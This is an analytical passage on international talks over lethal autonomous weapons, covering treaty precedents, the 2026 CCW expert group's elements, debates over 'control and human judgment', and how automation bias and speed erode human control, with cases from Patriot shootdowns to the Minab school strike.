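Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) uses both agreements to argue that states already know how to write a treaty on autonomous weapons. It proposes a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, along with bans on weapons that by their nature lack such control and on weapons that use sensor data to select people as targets. States would also have to maintain control over other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and how long they operate.

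Human Rights Watch expects the general duty to "future-proof" the treaty, because the duty regulates conduct and so does not require drafters to predict every technology. It also cites the chemical convention and the laser protocol as evidence that a weapons ban can leave civilian uses of the same technology alone.

The best precedent for a duty about conduct is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, and later articles explain what this involves. Governments adopted the article in 1977 without listing weapons, and it applies unchanged to today's drones. A duty of human control would have the same structure. But Article 48 protects civilians from a particular harm, while states still disagree about whether human control is an end in itself or a way of complying with existing law.

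The chemical convention supports the argument less directly. Human Rights Watch describes it as applying only to toxic chemicals and equipment "designed to be used as weapons". That is accurate for munitions and equipment, but chemicals are judged by how someone intends to use them. The difference matters for technology with both civilian and military uses. Industrial chlorine wasn't designed as a weapon, but it becomes one when someone decides to gas people with it. A treaty based only on design might miss a commercial drone that an army had turned into a weapon.

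Human Rights Watch also presents the chemical ban as partly a response to weapons that people cannot control, citing a 1969 UN report on how wind and weather affect the spread of gas. Such concerns helped persuade governments to negotiate, but the convention contains no test of control. It bans both a poison placed carefully on one person's door handle and a cloud of gas over a city. It is therefore good evidence that governments can ban a purpose, but weak evidence of whether they can judge degrees of control.

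Landmines are a closer precedent, because the law on them depends on who triggers the weapon. The Ottawa Convention covers mines designed to explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but it allows a soldier to watch an area and detonate a mine by remote control. Whether the victim or a soldier detonates the mine is still a yes-or-no question. An operator who supervises ten drones and has five seconds to stop each attack has some control, and a treaty on human control would have to specify whether that was enough.

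Human Rights Watch quotes the claim that states banned blinding lasers, an inhumane weapon, before anyone had used them. A 1997 CIA document casts some doubt on this. It reports more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and infers that Iraq used some of the lasers specifically to injure people. Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. This difference weakens the precedent considerably, because governments gave up one unpopular use of lasers, while several armed forces already rely on autonomous missile defences.

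### Purpose is not control

The general purpose criterion works because a lawful user and a poisoner use the same chemical for different purposes. Users of autonomous weapons usually don't differ in this way. A commander who supervises a drone closely and one who launches it and walks away may both want to destroy the same tank, and differ only in how they use the weapon.

The test drone shows where a rule about purpose could still help. A treaty could borrow the laser protocol's wording and ban weapons specifically designed, as one of their functions, to select and attack people without human intervention. The original drone would be lawful under that rule because its target profile is a tank, even though the tank has a crew. The updated drone would be illegal. Its new target profile would be strong evidence that its makers had designed it to attack people, and they could not defend it by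 saying that it also attacks vehicles.

A manufacturer might then sell a drone with no target profiles and let each army load its own. Wording based on intention, as in the chemical convention, would cover an army that kept such drones to use against people. But the intention would be hard to prove, because an army can copy software in seconds, without building a new factory or storing large amounts of an unusual material.

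The chemical convention's test of types and quantities suggests a partial answer. Stuart Russell has proposed a similar test for drones, in which the number of piloted drones should roughly match the number of piloting stations. An army with 10,000 supposedly piloted drones and 50 stations would have to explain the mismatch, just as a laboratory would have to explain holding tonnes of nerve agent. A mismatch would be weaker evidence if one station could control many drones, or if the army kept a large reserve to replace losses.

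A rule based on purpose would apply equally to the original drone's safe and dangerous missions, because the drone's purpose is to destroy tanks whether it is used in an empty desert or near a village. A duty of human control could require tighter limits near the village.

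## What have governments agreed to write down?

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Their central standard is that people must exercise enough control and judgement to keep the use of a weapon lawful. The drafts also mentioned operational limits, such as how long and over what area a weapon may operate, without giving figures, and they did not restrict a weapon's weight, range or payload. The elements are not binding, but they are the most detailed text on the subject that the United States, Russia, China and the supporters of a treaty have all accepted, so negotiations on any later treaty will probably start from them.

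### From the rolling text to the September elements

The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it as states commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems), prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. For other autonomous weapons it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it listed measures that states should take:

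- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and considers ethics
- limit the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
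- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Read literally, the last measure would have kept autonomous weapons from attacking people at all. The original test drone could have met it, but the updated one could not.

After a session in March 2026, the Chair issued a new version on 5 June and made it the core of a draft report in July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed this draft and found that it captured much of the substance of the talks. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger. Its summary includes the first four December measures, including the limit on engagements, but not the perimeter or the restriction to military objects.

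The Chair circulated further suggestions on 11 August to test possible compromises. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the final session's opening, he told delegates on 31 August that they had the room for only 30 more hours. They needed slightly longer, so on the evening of 4 September the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that keeps the official date from changing, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

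Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as significantly watered down and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The table compares the December text with the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and uses "probably" where the evidence is indirect.

| Subject | 18 December 2025 | September 2026 |
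|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Use when effects cannot be anticipated | Prohibited | Probably still prohibited |
| Number of engagements | Listed among the limits | Probably removed |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | Not without human intervention, if significant | Probably removed |
| Review of modified weapons | Recommended | Probably removed |
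| Manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Restricted | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with lethal results, without an operator intervening. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

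Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put on record that the group understood this wording to refer to what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function (United Nations transcript, 4 September). States had considered wording based on purpose but did not adopt it. Earlier that week, Ireland had opposed adding "designed to" because the phrase would create a loophole (United Nations transcript, 31 August).

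The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. Under similar wording, a manufacturer could keep a drone out of the category by selling it as a piloted aircraft and describing its autonomous mode as a back-up for lost radio links. Under paragraph 25, the drone is in the category because it has that mode. A Patriot battery would probably be covered too, even if its crew normally approve each shot, because it can also fire without them. It is less clear how the paragraph applies to a piloted drone that needs only a software update to become autonomous. If states treated such a drone as already capable, they would have to include a large share of the remote-controlled drones now in service.

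States argued at length about the word "lethal". The United Nations transcript of 1 September shows Israel and Greece asking for an explicit reference to lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure. Panama had pointed out the day before that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property from damage. Under the compromise, a system must be capable of killing, but it still counts when an armed force uses it only to destroy objects, as when a Harpy strikes an unattended radar.

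Paragraph 25 excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The Chair explained that a group means a particular formation they have identified, and that a category of targets is not enough. Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. The test drone searches for tanks in general, so the paragraph covers it. The paragraph would exclude the same drone if its operator had already found a convoy and sent the drone after it. This resembles the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini would make for missiles fired at a specific line of tanks.

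Ireland and Brazil saw a gap here, because an operator's knowledge of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. After half an hour, the convoy may have left the road and a line of buses may have taken its place. Brazil proposed that people also be required to determine when and in what circumstances the weapon attacks. China objected that armed forces have used weapons triggered by their targets since the First World War, and that nobody who lays such a weapon knows when it will go off. In China's view, a condition about the moment of engagement would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category. Singapore added that an operator can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, because the weather and the enemy may change them.

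### Sari's criticism

Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be functionally integrated, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The Chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing and that delegations would understand it more uniformly. Sari doubts this. In a networked force, one sensor may detect a possible target, another system may confirm it and a third may attack, and these roles can change, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

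The capability test makes the category wider still. EJIL: Talk! argues that, read literally, the test could include sensors and software that are not weapons, because they can help select a target. Parties to the first Additional Protocol might then have to review this equipment as part of a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether states intended it.

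The paragraph can also be read more narrowly, because it attributes the capability to the combination and not to each component. This reading would exclude a radar that has never been connected to a weapon, but it does not help much with a network in which any radar can be connected to any launcher within seconds.

The wording does not depend on a type of sensor, software or vehicle, so it is unlikely to miss new dangers. It is more likely to cover too much, as more ordinary equipment becomes able to recognise and track things. Paragraph 25 determines which systems the other elements cover but does not itself ban them, so the effect of including too much depends on how demanding those elements are. States also agreed that the description does not prejudice any future understanding, so they could narrow it later by consensus.

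### Why "control" now comes first

The Chair's August suggestions changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modifies "control". Delegates spent much of 1 September on this change. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Israel said the old phrase was easy to read as a duty of ongoing human control over the weapon. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement beforehand, when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain supported the change because armed forces rely on many kinds of control, and control by a person is only one of them.

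Pakistan replied that all control is human control, because people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that a text saying only "control" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Finland's statement later that afternoon suggests the worry was reasonable. Finland argued that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer stop it, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can still abort the attack. Such a fail-safe may well save civilians, but it cannot be held responsible for a mistake.

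Belgium reminded the others that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". Several of these states were willing to accept the new word order if the sentences after it made clear what people had to do.

The Chair had suggested that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects that the attack will comply with IHL. Pakistan thought this was too weak, because a commander could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith before the launch, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care in the first Additional Protocol requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel, by contrast, objected that the wording might require a human determination for each use.

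Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway, which wanted to build on Ireland's wording, answered that the wording did not mean constant supervision. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to act on it at that moment.

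The adopted text uses the new order. The following week, Italy told a preparatory meeting that under the text people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The United States and Australia also treated control and judgement as ways of complying with international humanitarian law.

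The September elements largely follow this view and do not make human control a separate requirement. An operator of the original test drone who chooses a suitable area, knows how the software performs and limits the flight time could therefore probably claim indirect control. The claim would be weak near a village, where the operator could not expect the attack to comply with the law. But if engineers built a drone that could reliably tell tanks from buses and notice a family nearby, states would have little reason under the text to demand more human involvement.

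Human Rights Watch also criticises the elements because they now refer only to IHL, rather than to all international law. The change may be slightly smaller than that, because the Chair, when presenting the report, referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict". This is close to a compromise the United States had proposed, and Norway understood that wording to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

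### What happened to the listed measures

States disagreed about whether the listed measures were mandatory or optional. The ICRC described them as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It argued that they were already very general, since they set no precise limit on area or time. Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the Chair's draft because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This helped states agree, but it doesn't tell a commander whether the measures are required.

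The United States proposed dividing the list of measures into two groups. It considered three measures always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. Others, such as cancelling an attack or disabling a weapon that no longer serves its purpose, would apply only to the extent feasible. This is a coherent reading of existing law, but what is feasible depends partly on how a manufacturer builds the weapon. For example, a state that buys drones without a radio link can truthfully say that recalling them is not feasible.

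#### The number of engagements

By 1 September the Chair's suggestions no longer mentioned limiting the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. Denmark welcomed the deletion. One argument against the limit was that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway agreed that it did but wanted the limit back, arguing that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC also asked for its return. China wanted to go further and remove the references to scale, duration and area, leaving only the types of target.

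Nothing in the Chair's later explanations suggests that he restored the limit, so it probably stayed out. Its removal matters more than the argument about duplication implies, because a cap on attacks is one of the more durable operational limits. A commander could still impose a cap under the heading of scale, but other states would have less basis for asking why if a commander did not.

The ICRC also failed to win clear support for restoring an older restriction that allowed attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which are military whatever their crews are doing. A house becomes a military objective only while soldiers use it, so a weapon that recognises houses could attack one that is no longer a lawful target.

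#### Predictability and explainability

The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December text. Drafters added them during 2026. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the additions because they would help people understand a weapon and be accountable for it, according to the United Nations transcript. Two days later, the report no longer contained them.

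The main objection seems to have been legal. On 3 September the Chair acknowledged that some delegations thought terms in this part of the text were not agreed in IHL and not understood by everyone in the same way. According to the United Nations transcript, he tried to keep the terms by explaining what each required. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they can understand it, reasoning that nobody can guarantee understanding.

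The adopted report kept a weaker version of the idea. When presenting it, the Chair said its safeguards rest on a requirement that the use and expected effects of a weapon "can be understood". An engineer can test whether a drone makes the same choice when shown the same scene twice, but it is harder to test whether its effects can be understood, or to decide who must be able to understand them.

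The December ban on using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated is a separate provision, and it was still in the text late in the session. The draft then had three prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33, matching the three bans on use in the December version. One delegation defended them as a group in a debate transcribed by the United Nations. Human Rights Watch does not list the ban among the losses, so it probably survived in some form. It adds little for parties to the first Additional Protocol, which already prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited. It could matter more for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States and Türkiye, if a later instrument made the ban binding.

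#### Manufacture and transfer

The December text also told states not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The Chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the danger that exported weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient.

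This, together with the loss of the references to design and development, leaves the elements focused on the moment of use. Years before that moment, engineers make many of the choices that determine how much control an operator can have, such as whether a drone has a stop command.

#### Weapons that change after review

The clause on mission parameters used three different qualifiers in nine months. In December it barred a weapon from "significantly" modifying its parameters by itself. In August the word was "substantially", and on 3 September the Chair replaced this with "material" because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. The new term probably would not have settled whether a drone that gradually expands what it classifies as a tank violates the clause.

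Some states objected to the substance of the clause as well as its wording. The United States saw practical and legal problems with it. Israel argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set in advance, and wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. China feared that the clause would in effect require constant human control. Belgium supported the clause but noted that it would let an employee of the manufacturer approve the change, and asked that the approver be someone operating the system.

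Accounts conflict on whether the clause survived. On 4 September, a few hours before states adopted the report, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. In the following week's debate, which the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on a system's changes to its mission parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report. Türkiye had prepared its statement before the adoption. States therefore probably removed the clause in the last hours, when, according to Austria, a few delegations brought in "partly fundamental changes". Alternatively, a shorter version may have remained that France did not consider a real limit.

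France said the adopted text also omits legal reviews of modified systems. The United States confirmed that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The text does refer to legal reviews in general, which Türkiye intends to conduct according to its own obligations.

These two gaps matter a great deal for the test drone's update. The December text recommended a new review after any change with a significant impact on how a weapon selects targets, which would clearly include an update that adds people to the target profiles. It also addressed learning in the field, which this drone does. Under the September elements, the updated drone still has to comply with IHL, and people still have to exercise control and judgement over it. But little in those elements would contradict a government that treated the update as routine maintenance.

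### The choice before the Review Conference

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Deciding how to continue was harder, because states had to choose between negotiating an instrument and holding more discussions.

Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough to adopt anything.

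At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria called for a protocol, arguing that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the open issues. South Africa also wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland still aimed for a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama doubted that a group repeating the last ten years' discussions was worth the cost, and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days if states merely renewed the old mandate. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had renewed their joint appeal for states to conclude negotiations.

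Russia welcomed the report and wanted the group to continue, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considers existing law sufficient and thinks each state should choose its own forms of human control. This would keep the phrase "control and human judgment" but let the states it is supposed to restrain decide almost entirely what it means. Türkiye went further in one respect, insisting that the elements should not become the basis for a binding instrument or affect legitimate research and industry.

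The United States called the elements a significant accomplishment and asked for more time. It suggested a mandate of several years with more meetings, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply IHL to these weapons. Such exchanges could make a standard more precise, because governments would have to describe what they require of an operator, but they could also take up several years in which states write nothing binding.

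The CCW's member states scheduled the Review Conference for 16 to 20 November 2026. The elements leave open whether an eventual instrument would be legally binding, because the group's mandate required it to draft them without prejudging that question. Under the consensus rule, Russia or Türkiye could block a binding protocol even if every other party supported it.

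## Can technology empty human control of meaning while the rule still stands?

The September 2026 elements require people to exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons, and a later treaty could keep that wording for decades. Armed forces could claim to comply throughout, even as the people in charge had less time, less information and more weapons to supervise each year. This objection applies even to a precise standard. If a state defined human control as a person's approval of each target, for example, the approval could still become a formality.

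Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that technology has already made human control of air defence systems meaningless in two senses. An operator may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast or too complex. Control may also come to mean less over time, as armed forces hand one task after another to the machine and get used to the result. This gradual change is harder for a treaty to prevent because nobody decides to lower the standard.

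### How control becomes thinner

Speed is the simplest cause. Iran's Russian-made Tor-M1 air defence system can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target. A person can press a button in that time, but can hardly check the identification. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC blog essay that does not represent the organisation's position, uses research on two types of reasoning to explain the problem. Deliberate reasoning is slow and draws on more memory. Automatic reasoning is quick, but it plays down doubt, fits fragments of information into a familiar story and overlooks missing evidence. The faster a machine works, the more its operator has to rely on automatic reasoning.

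Software that learns from data is also hard to predict. The ICRC essay points out that such a system can use only what someone has turned into data, and that it learns fixed categories such as chairs and cats more easily than changing relationships such as enmity. Even its engineers may not be able to follow its calculations. Operators then have little idea when it is likely to fail, so they don't know when to intervene. In September, states deleted the wording on predictability and explainability that addressed this problem.

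Control also becomes thinner when one person supervises many weapons. Suppose the maker of the test drone adds a veto, so that the drone attacks a matching vehicle unless the operator stops it within a few seconds. Each drone finds a match every 10 minutes on average. Checking a match takes the operator one minute, and they can check only one at a time. If matches occur at random, the share that nobody checks is

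U = a / (1 + a)

where a is the number of drones, multiplied by the checking time and divided by the average time between a drone's matches. With one drone, a is 0.1 and about 9% of matches go unchecked. The share rises to 33% with five drones, 50% with ten and 67% with twenty. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule that a person must be able to veto every attack can lose its effect. The operator of twenty drones could veto any one attack, but would have no chance to consider most of them.

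If the drones instead waited for approval, the operator would have to decide on every attack. But ten drones would send matches as fast as the operator could check them, so a queue would build up and the operator would be under pressure to spend less than a minute on each.

Software that proposes targets can create the same pressure without any autonomous weapon. Armed forces call it a decision-support system, because a person can accept or reject what it suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used one such system, Maven, to achieve results comparable to those of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those staff presumably noticed mistakes as they handled the evidence, and a smaller team has fewer chances to do so.

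### What happened in air defence

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems with some automated functions. Diplomats rarely object to these systems because the systems defend a limited area against missiles and aircraft.

The American Patriot is the best-documented case. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army ran it in automatic mode, in which the crew can do little except veto an attack. In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. Another battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot responded by firing at the battery. The shootdowns were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18%. That is too few engagements to estimate a reliable error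 rate, but the Army itself called the 18% rate unacceptable.

Several ordinary failures led to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot software classified objects by features such as flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered many types found around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met those criteria. The Patriot crew sent an electronic signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but got no reply. They then had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

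The Army had grown used to relying on the Patriot system over the previous 12 years. Official figures credited Patriots with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9%. By then the system's reputation had encouraged the Army to keep using automatic mode, reduce training and assign less experienced crews. The Army knew that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but expected a technical fix soon. As the Army relied more on the system, crews became less able to notice its mistakes.

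The crew's job had also changed, from controlling a weapon to monitoring one. People who monitor a weapon have too little to do for long periods and then too much to do within seconds. They also get less practice at the decisions they must take over when the software fails. Bode and Watts therefore propose three conditions for meaningful control, which they want states to write into law. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices instead of just trusting them. These conditions would rule out much current practice in air defence, where operators often have only seconds.

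Two other shootdowns complicate the argument. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Commanders had warned air defence units to expect cruise missiles. The operator tried to get authorisation but could not reach anyone, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian officials maintained that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think the crew was operating the system manually, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them.

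The other case is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew disregarded it. In both cases people had more control than the Patriot crews and used it badly. A rule that only increased the number of human decisions would not have helped.

Bode and Watts chose cases in which something went wrong, so their study cannot show how often operators catch a machine's errors. Their claim that these practices have created a norm is also debatable. Governments may accept little human control over missile defence because they would otherwise be hit, without accepting it for a drone that searches a town. Still, the practice has shaped how people understand the standard, since Horowitz and Scharre took existing weapons, including missile defences, as their starting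 point.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Army's trust in the Patriot is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Psychologists have studied both for decades, but seldom in military tasks.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy from details such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether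 the advice was right.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after the algorithm's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes corrected a mistake, so the figures measure how far people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing made a difference of less than two percentage points.

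In the newer study, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 9.0% of trials for the comparison group. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

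Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common problem. That figure may be too high. The 516 trials nearly match the total of about 524 easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received advice from an algorithm, so they seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

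The result for wrong advice is still encouraging. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Training may explain this, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets knew more about AI to begin with and the comparison group had taken part three years earlier.

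The experiment's advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded military system might be right hundreds of times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore find a system's remaining mistakes harder to catch as its software improves. Individual judgement also wouldn't help much if an army's procedures led operators to trust the machine too much, as Patriot training did.

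### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, jamming has given armed forces a practical reason to let software carry out the last part of an attack. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the drone's link to the pilot in the final seconds. Engineers have therefore added software that takes over once the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. It follows the vehicle's shape from one image to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

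The pilot has still chosen the target, so this drone would fall outside the category in paragraph 25 of the September elements. But nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. If a bus passes in front of the marked truck, the software may start to follow the bus, and the pilot may never find out. The drone would be allowed under Horowitz and Scharre's account but not under the academics' stricter version.

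A software change alone would let a drone that loses its link early in its flight search for a target by itself. If the enemy jammed most flights, this back-up mode would become the usual way of attacking. There is little public evidence of how often either side in the war in Ukraine lets drones choose targets this way, so the war serves better as an illustration of how practice could erode the standard than as proof that it has.

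Technology can also preserve control. Both sides fly some drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it shows that armed forces can sometimes protect the pilot's connection to a drone instead of making the drone more autonomous.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. After a month the total was 13,000. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets, so senior commanders receive in minutes information that used to take hours or days to reach them.

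A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. If 20 reviewers had shared the 1,000 targets over 24 hours, they could have spent almost half an hour on each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review was exceedingly small, and that meaningful human control over which targets forces strike is becoming harder to ensure. Outsiders would need figures on staffing and review times to test his claim about the time for review.

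Early reports on Israel's Lavender software suggested that operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on each person it listed. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, slower review alone would not have solved the problem, because reviewers would still have applied the same threshold.

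On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings.

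The role of AI is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). All three statements could be true. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record. An analyst using the same record without AI could have made the same mistake.

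Software could still have made the mistake more likely to end in an attack by quickly passing an old record, among hundreds of others, to people with little time to question it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions. He warned that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer describes Minab as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

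A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the strike, whatever the inquiry finds. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* distinguishes autonomous weapons from AI that helps people make targeting decisions. If a person approved the school as a target and a munition flew where it was sent, the strike would fall outside paragraph 25, like the attack on the marked truck. In that case, limits on weight, search area or learning would not have applied either, because the munition did not search for a target. The law of war, including the duty to verify targets, did apply.

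Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels have a similar gap, because their default lets a person choose among targets that a program suggests. That person may know almost nothing about each target except what the program displays. The operator of the original test drone, who has studied one stretch of desert and sends a single drone to look for tanks, may well understand the attack better. States could close the gap by requiring human control over every decision to use force, whether software chooses the target or only suggests it. That would extend the requirement well beyond the autonomous weapons that the Geneva talks cover.

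### Making the standard demand more

Supporters of the standard can reply that it should become stricter in practice as machines get faster. If people must understand an attack, armed forces would have to slow down a system that leaves no time for this, restrict where they use it or stop using it. A rule that required only an approval for each attack would not become stricter, since an approval would count whether it took an hour or two seconds.

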